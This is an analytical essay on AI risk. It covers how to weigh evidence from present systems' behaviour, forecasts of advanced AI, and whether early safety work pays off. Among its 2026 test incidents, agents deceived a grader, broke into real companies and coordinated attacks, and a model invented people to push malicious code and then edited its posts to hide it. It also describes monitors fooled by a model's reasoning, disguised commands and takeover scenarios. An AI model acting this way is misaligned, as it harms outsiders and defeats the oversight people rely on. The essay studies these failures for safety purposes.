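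Opposition of this kind could change the outcome, but it has to come early. Strikes and boycotts work while firms still need workers and customers, so people would have to act before AI became as capable as they feared. Jedlička doesn't claim that they would win, or that the struggle would be peaceful. He coins the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by the expectation that extremely powerful AI is close, and thinks some of the worst disruption could come before such AI arrives.

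## What can present systems tell us about far more capable ones?

How hard people try to keep control of advanced AI will depend on what they expect it to do, but they can study only AI that already exists. Some people see its blunders and conclude that its successors will be no threat. Others see that it mostly behaves well and expect the same of its successors. Still others see it misbehave and expect more capable systems to do worse. There has been more evidence for this last view since July 2026, when AI agents under test broke into a real company's servers.

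### What each conclusion depends on

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) is an example of reasoning from the failures of present systems. It noted that a new OpenAI model made up answers about 37% of the time, and that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician. It concluded that human-level AI seemed remote, leaving plenty of time to make it safe.

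The failures of present systems are evidence that later ones won't be dangerous only if later ones will share those failures. Brookings gave some reasons to expect this, such as the view that a system trained on language alone can't reach human intelligence. But an error rate doesn't show whether the errors are permanent. The blogger thezvi, in *The Three AI Pills*, complains that people point to details where AI does poorly and presume that nobody will fix them. A system also doesn't have to be good at everything to be dangerous.

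To infer from present systems' good behaviour that far more capable ones will also behave well, we must assume that present systems behave well because of their aims, not because they lack the chance to do otherwise. A cashier who has never held the key to the safe hasn't shown that he wouldn't rob it. We must also assume that training will keep producing the same aims as systems become more capable. Anthropic was careful about this in April 2026, when it amended its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) to clarify that certain statements about risk covered failures like those it had seen in its model Claude Mythos Preview, "not all future alignment risks".

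Predicting danger from future AI systems based on the misbehaviour of present ones assumes that the cause of the misbehaviour will persist and that safeguards won't keep up with what the later systems can do. Neither is guaranteed. Airliners, for example, are larger and faster than they were in the 1950s but crash far less often, because investigators studied the wreckage and manufacturers changed the designs.

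### How much good behaviour should count

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows why good behaviour by a weak system is weak evidence. Suppose there are only two possibilities. Under the worrying hypothesis, W, present training methods produce systems that would turn on people once they were powerful enough to succeed. Under the reassuring hypothesis, R, they don't. Someone with no idea which is true starts at 50% for each. If G stands for good behaviour by a present system, then:

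P(W given G) = P(G given W) × P(W) ÷ [P(G given W) × P(W) + P(G given R) × P(R)]

A system too weak to do great harm has little to gain by turning on people, so it would probably behave well under either hypothesis. If good behavior (G) has a probability of 0.95 under both, the updated estimate is 0.475 ÷ (0.475 + 0.475) = 50%, the same as the starting estimate.

Suppose that systems with dangerous aims would sometimes reveal them, so that G has a probability of only 0.7 under W. The probability of W given G is then 0.35 ÷ (0.35 + 0.475), or about 42%. Good behaviour is a little reassuring, but not enough for someone who was already worried to stop worrying.

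More tests would help if their results were independent. Ten good results, each with those same probabilities, would bring the estimate below 5%. But a system that behaved well in one test because it recognized that it was being tested would probably recognize the other nine too, in which case ten passes would provide little more evidence than one.

Bad behaviour is stronger evidence than good behaviour. With the same numbers, a system misbehaves with probability 0.3 under W and 0.05 under R, so one instance of misbehaviour raises the estimate from 50% to 86%. The increase depends on how rarely a harmless system would misbehave. If the testers had switched off the system's safeguards and given it an impossible task, even a system that would never turn on people might misbehave 20% of the time, and the estimate would rise only to 60%. Much of the disagreement about the incidents of 2026 is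 about how likely a harmless system would have been to misbehave in the same conditions.

### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested its models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in breaking into software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what the agents did from their messages and about 1,300 transcripts. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and Ryan Greenblatt at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI under control.

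About 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another, and between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in which they took control of some of its servers and obtained private data. About 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

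The agents were trying to pass their test. Many had tasks that nobody could solve in the way the instructions required. They soon found ways to get the answers by cheating, but their messages show that they expected an automated grader to check their method and fail them. Hundreds of agents then worked on ways to deceive the grader, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the grader never checked their method, so the attack did not improve their scores.

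Karnofsky asked readers to assume that hundreds of millions of AI copies would coordinate against people. These agents coordinated without anyone telling them to. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and some ruined their own chance of passing so that others could learn from the result. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the attack joined in. They also got in each other's way, and a few refused to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical" and left.

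The incident also bears on Thorstad's objection that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. OpenAI describes agents that stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and access because the group might need them. That is a kind of power-seeking, but everything the agents did was meant to get a good mark, which is far from what Thorstad calls catastrophic goal pursuit.

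Some agents recognized in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. One stopped because the users had not asked for an attack on an outside company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and resumed. OpenAI concludes that its models were too ready to adopt goals from other agents.

OpenAI had left off most of the safeguards it uses in its products. When it later measured how often a model attacked computer systems during these exercises, adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls cut the rate by a factor of more than 100. So the incident is better evidence of what such models do with few restraints than of what they do in ordinary use of ChatGPT.

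The investigation also had limits. Wijk and colleagues had six days on site, could not run the main model themselves and did not study how its training had produced the behaviour. Three people could not read all the material, or anything close to it, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse most of it. They note that this model had taken part in the attack, and they can't rule out that it misled them.

### Fake identities and real targets

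The same month, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to find protected information on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organizations.

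| Model | Runs | Runs with such actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainers rejected the code.

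These percentages are rough, because the runs affected one another. One agent posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. Mistakes in the instructions led some agents to conclude that no permitted solution existed. AISI doubts that these mistakes explain everything, since in some runs the agent had all it needed to solve the task properly. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive outsiders, because AISI had not thought that models trained to behave well needed to be told.

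Anthropic had found similar behaviour in its own tests, where Claude models broke into real systems in four incidents (Anthropic, 2026). The models were told that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it open. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target with a similar name, downloaded its users' data and deleted records. An unreleased model broke into outside accounts but stopped once it recognized that they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

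The attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's four incidents caused present harm. The models were being tested, but they broke into real companies, some of which lost data. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that two of the organizations had not noticed the intrusions until Anthropic told them. The AISI incident was closer to a near miss, since agents deceived real people and wasted their time, but AISI found no resulting damage. Even someone who cares only about present harms has reason to care about these incidents, whatever they imply about the future.

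In all these cases, the models were pursuing a task that people had set. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted. This fault is different from having a hidden plan, but anyone harmed by it may not notice the difference, and a more capable system with the same fault could do much more damage.

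### When models recognize a test

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI for deception, reported that models sometimes recognized they were being tested and behaved better when they did. Good test results may therefore be weak evidence of how a model behaves when it takes a situation to be real.

In the 2026 incidents, by contrast, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the real internet was a simulation. Anthropic at first accepted that the model believed this, and in July it described its incidents as closer to operational failures. It had changed its mind by September, after its researchers replayed parts of the run with the evidence edited to make it clearer that the targets were real. The edits made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the proof was unmistakable. Other copies of Mythos 5,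 shown the same evidence without the earlier context, were much more likely to read it as real. The model's reasoning seems to have been biased towards conclusions that let it continue.

In October, AISI (2026) examined why the model had acted as it did in the institute's own incident. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in a simulation and found that Mythos 5 often attacked even where, if asked, it answered that attacking would harm real people. Results were similar but less pronounced in models from other companies. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026), the rate of attacks did not fall when the researchers repeatedly edited the model's summary of its work so far to state that the target was a real person with no part in the test.

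Anthropic's replays of the same incident produced a more hopeful result. Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, but in only 13% when researchers had inserted remarks about the risk to real people into its earlier reasoning. Once an attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in 2% of cases, and in 5% when it was also told that the targets were real and the approach was wrong. One possible explanation for these findings is that considering the harm before committing to a plan affects the model's behavior more than bare facts about the target do.

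Newer models did better than Mythos 5. In Anthropic's September tests, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In October, three other models began the attack in 0 to 13% of replays (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). These results count against the simple idea that more capable systems behave worse. AISI found biased reasoning more often in Mythos 5 than in Anthropic's less capable models, but Anthropic found that such reasoning had generally declined from one released model to the next, except in Mythos 5.

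It isn't clear what made the newer models better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was improved training or the models' greater awareness of being tested. Anthropic has some evidence that training helped, since adding exercises in good conduct reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. But it also warns that its newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the situation was simulated, which was true of these replays.

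Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. That seems right for Mythos 5, which also described the situation as a simulation when the targets were real. Good results are harder to interpret, though, since a model might pass a test because it recognises that it is being tested.

The number of harmful actions can rise even when their rate falls. If a company cut the rate in a given type of situation from 80% to 30%, but ran its agents in three times as many of those situations, the number of incidents would rise slightly.

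### Whether people can read a model's reasoning

Researchers know as much as they do about these incidents because present models write out their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they act. This text often contains frank admissions. OpenAI uses other AI models to monitor it, but did not do so in the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

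The monitors did worse on Anthropic's most serious incident, the Mythos 5 case. When Anthropic ran its new monitors on the old transcripts, those that read the reasoning after the fact missed the case because the model's argument that everything was simulated persuaded them too. Separate monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour. A model's written reasoning also doesn't always include everything that affects its decisions, so a harmless-looking explanation may not be the real one.

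Records of what agents do can be false as well. Wijk and colleagues found that an agent had disguised one command as another in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. All the examples they noticed were small, obvious trials, but better disguises would have been harder to notice. The agents were trying to deceive the automated grader and showed no sign of altering their written reasoning, so investigators had a fairly candid account of what they did. A system trying to deceive the investigators might not leave such a candid account.

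This source of evidence may be getting weaker. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its newest flagship, is harder to monitor. If this trend continues, people could have less insight into the systems that most need watching, and a fall in reported incidents could mean either that systems are behaving better or that fewer problems are being detected.

### Can people learn before it is too late?

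In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that nobody could learn from the first failure in which AI systems took control of the world. When a rocket explodes, its engineers can study the debris and build another, but after an AI takeover nobody would be in a position to build a better version. People would have to learn all their lessons from systems too weak to take control, then apply them, without a trial run, to systems that could.

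Almost by definition, nobody gets a second try after a failure that ends human control. People disagree about whether smaller failures beforehand would teach them enough. Engineers can test a new bridge by parking loaded lorries on it before it opens, but they can't test an AI system by giving it real power over a country, because its doing the wrong thing would itself be the disaster. They can simulate that power, but models can recognize simulations.

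People who favour gradual deployment think developers can learn enough from small failures. A developer gives a new model to a few users, watches what it does and widens access only when the problems look manageable. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues for this approach from Anthropic's experience. Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before wider use inside the company, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, while staff were using it under monitoring. The Institute still wants testing before release, but thinks control should depend more on staged release and live monitoring.

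The events of 2026 support part of this case. Mythos 5 was tested before its release, and in its June system card Anthropic (2026) rated the model's alignment risk "very low", which did not rule out problems. But Anthropic later admitted that its checks had not warned of misalignment as severe as it found in the incidents. That misalignment came to light only through real use of the internet, and the damage was small enough that everyone could carry on and make changes.

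Some of those changes are substantial. OpenAI now monitors the reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or testing, and expects staff to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. It also rewards models in training for reporting that a task is broken instead of trying increasingly risky ways around it. AISI no longer gives agents internet access by default in these tests.

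But people can learn from a failure only if they notice it in time, and in 2026 they were often slow. One of OpenAI's teams saw agents using a message board in late May, six weeks before the attack. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know what those messages meant, and OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only on 20 July, after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in. Anthropic did not find its January incident until August.

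People also have to find the cause, and nobody has fully done so. OpenAI suspects that training agents to work in teams taught them to cooperate where they shouldn't. It also found that attempts to probe the limits of the test environment became more common during training. Anthropic looked for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and could not identify a single one. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks outside investigators would need to run the models involved, search the training data, and retrain models without parts of that data to see what changes. Wijk and colleagues had much less access.

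People then have to apply the lesson to the next generation of models before those models become too capable for it to hold. AISI admits that its rule on internet access was acceptable for earlier models and that it did not reconsider the rule quickly enough as models became more capable. Yudkowsky and Soares fear the same mistake on a larger scale, with people relying on a precaution because it worked on weaker systems.

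Cotra, speaking for herself and not for METR, is more alarmed in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She thinks that within another six months agents will probably be able to sustain a hidden operation inside an AI company, and that they could then recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and slowly gain control of its research. The agents in July made little effort to hide from people, but she thinks they easily could have, so there may not be another warning as clear.

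Cotra's "halfway" is an impression, since there is no scale for measuring the distance. A commenter on her post listed ways AI might take over, such as superhuman persuasion, robots or a biological weapon, and thought most would still be out of reach in six months. Another reader replied that Cotra meant only the first step, the hidden operation, would come that soon. The later steps would still require people to keep supplying computing power and handing over work without noticing anything wrong. Someone who believes in gradual deployment would expect to catch the problem at one of those steps.

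Gradual deployment probably works well against recklessness, because reckless systems cause visible trouble early. All the 2026 incidents look like recklessness of this kind. Gradual deployment would do much less against the kind of system Carlsmith describes, which behaves well until it has a good chance of succeeding. Nothing in 2026 shows that such systems exist, but these tests wouldn't have revealed one.

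### What would favour each side

The case for gradual learning would be stronger if newer models also misbehaved less in records of ordinary work, where they had no reason to suspect a test. It would also be stronger if training against one fault reduced other, untargeted faults. For example, a model trained to report broken cybersecurity exercises might also stop falsifying figures when it can't finish a company's accounts. If developers regularly caught incidents within minutes instead of weeks, they would have more time to correct each mistake before the next model arrived.

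Yudkowsky and Soares's position would gain support if models passed every test and then misbehaved when they acquired some new power. It would also gain support from evidence that agents were hiding their actions from people and not just from an automated grader, or that training against bad behaviour had mainly taught them to conceal it. A long delay in discovering an incident would be a worse sign if the agents had caused the delay. Anthropic's seven-month delay was not of this kind, because its models had not tried to hide what they did.

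Several years without an incident would be hard to interpret, because it could mean either that developers had fixed the problem or that systems had learned to wait for a better opportunity to misbehave. Researchers would need another way to tell which was true, such as better tools for examining what happens inside a model.

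## Is it too early to worry about such systems?

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, said he didn't worry about AI turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. Nobody had landed there yet, so the problem could wait. The remark combines two claims people still make. One is that advanced AI is far off, and the other is that working on its dangers now is wasted effort because nobody knows what such systems will be like.

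How near a danger is doesn't settle whether to start working on it now. A town that needs thirty years to build a sea wall should start early even if it expects no flood for forty. A danger can also be close when nothing useful can be done about it. The economics blog Noahpinion takes roughly this second position, predicting that AI will surpass people in most fields within a fairly small number of years but expressing doubt that safety research could keep up with a sudden leap in AI's abilities.

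### When forecasters expect it

Forecasts of advanced AI differ by decades, partly because forecasters are predicting different things. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the views of a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction. Some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the group's latest estimates. The table compares both sets of forecasts with AI researchers' answers to a large survey in 2023.

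| Who answered, and when | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, April–May 2026 | AI outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 80% before 2100; if it happens, median year 2050 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Unaided machines outperform humans at every possible task | 50% by 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines could fully automate every occupation | 50% by 2116 |
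| AI Futures forecasters, November 2026 | AI can do all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |

The expert panel's definition is demanding: the AI must do better than 90% of professionals in each of these occupations, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. An AI that outperformed people at every desk job but one would not meet it. But the definition doesn't require any physical work, which the "most jobs" bar includes. Assuming such an AI arrives this century, the experts gave a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it arrives this century gives rough overall chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was slightly earlier, 2047.

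The two answers from 2023 show how much wording matters. The same group of researchers put "every task" 69 years before "every occupation". An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Perhaps "every task" made people think of puzzles and exams, while "every occupation" made them picture a machine replacing a nurse or a judge. A writer could use this survey to show that researchers expect to be overtaken in about twenty years or in about ninety. The answers had also changed a lot since the 2022 survey, when the dates were 13 years later for tasks and 48 years later for occupations.

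Lifland and colleagues also forecast an earlier milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher", which is reached when an AI company would rather rely only on automated researchers than on a team of the best human researchers working without AI. All the forecasters think this will probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Others who take the danger just as seriously are less sure. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance somewhat below 50% and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the normal expectation.

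The AI Futures Project has often changed its forecasts. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. Three months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved forecasts earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for when an AI company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for coding went from late 2029 to mid-2028. Forecasters should revise their views when the evidence changes, but revisions of this size are a reason not to plan around any one date.

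### What the trend in time horizons can support

Many early dates rely on a measure called the time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes 50% of the time. Its 80% horizon is the length it completes 80% of the time. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that most tests become useless once models get nearly everything right, but human working time puts one-second and eight-hour tasks on the same scale. METR could therefore compare GPT-2, which barely managed a coherent paragraph, with models released six years later.

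Progress has been faster than most forecasters expected. In the spring of 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that the best 80% horizon would rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos.

To extend such a trend, a forecaster needs a doubling time and a target:

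months needed = doubling time in months × log₂(target horizon ÷ present horizon)

In April, Kokotajlo put the doubling time at 4 months and guessed that automating a company's programming would take an 80% horizon of one year, or about 2,000 working hours. Reaching that from 3.1 hours takes 9.3 doublings, or 37 months, which gives mid-2029. His earlier estimates of 5.5 months and three years give 60 months, or the spring of 2031. His own forecasts come from a more complicated model, but this calculation shows how two reasonable changes of opinion can move the date by about two years.

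The target horizon is the weakest part of the forecast. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that they don't know which horizon would be enough to replace programmers, or whether any finite one would. A test made of self-contained tasks leaves out what a programmer learns from five years at a company, such as why it abandoned its last payment system.

The horizon also depends heavily on the success rate required. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about five hours, but The Decoder reports that its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. METR had so few long tasks that it attributed the top of its range for this model, over 20 hours, to noise. Models have since improved, which makes the shortage of long tasks worse. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving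 rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

People have extrapolated confidently from this sort of data before. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, recall that in 1904 the historian Henry Adams derived a general law of acceleration from the rate at which coal extraction doubled. He later predicted that progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Fisher and Severini argue that people who expect AI to transform society and people who don't mostly disagree about how technology develops over long periods, not about technical facts. That seems right about forecasts for 2050, but it is less true of forecasts for 2027, which depend on how much AI research AI already does, and researchers can partly measure that now.

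### How much AI speeds up AI research

The best evidence on this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). For 11 weeks, METR examined Anthropic's internal data, including test results for unreleased models, and interviewed its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

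That estimate draws on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as "confident" that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted. METR guesses that about 80% of the acceleration comes from the use of AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers.

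In informal polls, Anthropic employees using the best internal model gave a much higher figure, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, and had already criticized Anthropic in May for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions (METR, 2026). Even if the figure were accurate, it would not mean that the company moved 12 times as fast. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, five spent on coding and analysis and five waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the coding and analysis 12 times as fast, the project still takes about five and a half weeks, so it finishes less than twice as fast.

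Outsiders can't check METR's conclusion properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removal by saying the details could help others go faster. METR also pointed out that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Both would make the acceleration look larger than it is. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could argue that there was a single jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. The unreleased models make that reading hard to defend, but only Anthropic and METR have seen the data on them.

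The report still changed the minds of people who already expected fast progress. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of that happening by November below 4%, even in the most aggressive version of their model. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, a doubling of the pace that is plausibly due to AI. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, what she calls the naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

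Noahpinion summarizes the case against expecting that. The technologist Ramez Naam argued in September that AI could automate only short pieces of research, that each improvement in AI would add less speed than the last, and that further progress would need exponentially more money and computing power. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of progress had required more research spending than the one before. Naam had also seen no sign that progress was accelerating. METR's report is evidence that it was, but it doesn't answer the other arguments.

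AI progress will keep accelerating only if AI speeds up research faster than further improvements get harder. Suppose, for example, that the first improvement takes 12 months and each later one needs twice as much research as the one before. If every improvement makes research 1.5 times as fast, the second takes 16 months and the third about 21, so progress slows down even though AI keeps helping more. If every improvement makes research 2.5 times as fast, the second takes less than 10 months and the third less than 8. Nobody has good estimates for the next few years of how much harder improvements will get or how much each will speed up research. METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during its investigation.

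The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to improve at research as suddenly as it did at mathematics, because AI can practise on problems whose answers a computer can check. Much of AI research consists of such problems, since a computer can check whether a new training method raises a test score. Choosing which method should get three months of a company's computing power is harder to practise, because each attempt takes three months.

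### Whether such AI is possible at all

A few critics think the systems in these forecasts will never exist. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible, because a computer can only run mathematical models and nobody can build an adequate one of the mind. They don't claim that the mind is more than physical.

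Their argument relies on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if watching one case for long enough shows the same averages as looking at all possible cases at once. They borrow the example of a non-ergodic gamble that multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal chances. Averaged over all players, money grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins and loses equally often loses 10% of her money every two rounds. After 100 rounds, her $100 has become about 52 cents, while the average across all possible players is over $13,000 because a few are extremely lucky.

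Machine learning assumes that the data a system meets in use resembles the data it trained on. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour is non-ergodic, so the future keeps departing from the past and good results in training don't guarantee good results in use. They accept that a large enough neural network could in principle represent any continuous function on a fixed range of inputs, but this doesn't show that training would find the right function, or that intelligence is a fixed function. They also don't think simulating a brain would help, because someone would first have to measure the state of about 10²⁶ particles.

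These points give reason to doubt that success is guaranteed, but the argument works only if they rule success out. People also learn from the past and then act in a future that differs from it. Evolution produced the human mind without solving any equations for it. A system can also outperform people at a job without reproducing how they do it, as chess programs do. To show that advanced AI is impossible, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that most jobs require some ability that training can never produce, and the difficulty of modelling a whole person doesn't establish that.

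Their criticism of tests is better supported. OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. It also found that some models could reproduce solutions from memory. But memory can't explain everything present systems do. Rodriguez describes AI helping to settle a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years, so the answer could not have been in any training data. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were not repeating a known solution either.

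### Whether early work is wasted

Suppose that preparing for advanced AI takes ten years, including research, training inspectors and passing laws, and that the chance of its arriving within ten years is 20%. Anyone who waits until its arrival is certain accepts at least a 20% chance of being unprepared. Starting today doesn't remove that risk, since the AI could arrive in year six, but six years of preparation would then be in place instead of none. The general rule is:

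chance of being unprepared = chance that advanced AI arrives before (starting year + years of preparation needed)

By the expert panel's rough figures, a government that started preparing in 2029 would be ready by 2039, with a 20% risk of being too late. One that waited until 2040 would be ready by 2050, with a 40% risk. So even people who accept the panel's median of 2050 have a reason to start well before then, though whether a 20% risk justifies the expense is a separate question. They also can't count on much notice. In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report that, according to METR, understated how much the company's progress was accelerating.

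The example assumes that a year of work done now is worth as much as a year done later, but the second half of Ng's objection denies this. Someone writing building regulations for Mars in 1950 would have known little about the materials or even the air pressure, and engineers would probably have thrown the regulations away. Noahpinion gives a more current version of the objection, arguing that in an intelligence explosion, human safety research would immediately fall behind and a superintelligent AI would decide its own alignment. But it allows that such research might catch up if progress were steadier. Even in an explosion, the first AI to take over the research would be one that people had trained, and Lifland and colleagues think that starting with a misaligned one would put people in an extremely bad position.

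Past safety research gives some idea of how much early work applies to later systems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, spent much of the 2010s on the mathematics of idealized reasoning machines. The companies that later built large language models have made little use of this work.

Other early work applied surprisingly well to later systems. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", published in 2016 by Dario Amodei and several colleagues, listed practical safety problems, using a cleaning robot as its main example. If the robot were rewarded for seeing no mess, it might close its eyes. In the incidents of 2026, OpenAI's agents had the same fault when they worked on deceiving their grader. The paper had described the problem correctly ten years earlier, though for a different kind of machine, but its warning did not prevent it.

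A year later, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind who were worried about future AI taught a simulated figure to do a backflip. A person watched pairs of short clips and chose the better one, about 900 times. Developers later used the same method to turn programs that continued text into assistants such as ChatGPT, so safety research on simulated robots became part of how companies train present systems. The method also helped make those systems profitable, which may have brought advanced AI closer. It depends on people recognizing the better answer, so it may stop working on systems that outperform them.

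On this record, general descriptions of a fault and methods that researchers could test on real systems have lasted better than theories about one imagined design. Early work can be worth doing even if most of it proves useless. If only a third were useful, nine years of work would still save three years later. Some preparation hardly depends on a system's design. The investigators who reconstructed the Hugging Face attack came from organizations founded out of concern about more capable AI, and they had the skills to start within weeks. A law that gives inspectors access to a company's records would apply to almost any kind of system.

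If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, there is no time for a ten-year programme, and people should concentrate on what they can finish in months, such as protecting models from theft. If they are wrong, a plan made only for 2027 could leave the people working on it exhausted and discredited by 2030. thezvi concludes that a plan has to work in both cases.

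## Is advanced AI inevitable?

Forecasts of advanced AI usually assume that people will keep trying to build it. Lifland and colleagues, for example, assumed no deliberate slowdown when they gave their dates. Many people in the industry doubt that anyone could hold AI back for long. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told the New York Times in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible", deliberately echoing Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the making of the atomic bomb. Supporters of effective accelerationism, a movement that favours building AI as fast as possible, attribute the arrival of AGI to the second law of thermodynamics.

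### What people mean by "inevitable"

People who call advanced AI inevitable may mean at least four different things. The weakest claim is that advanced AI is possible, because nothing in physics rules it out. Two stronger claims are that someone will build it eventually and that someone will build it by a certain date, such as 2035. The strongest is that someone will build it whatever people decide.

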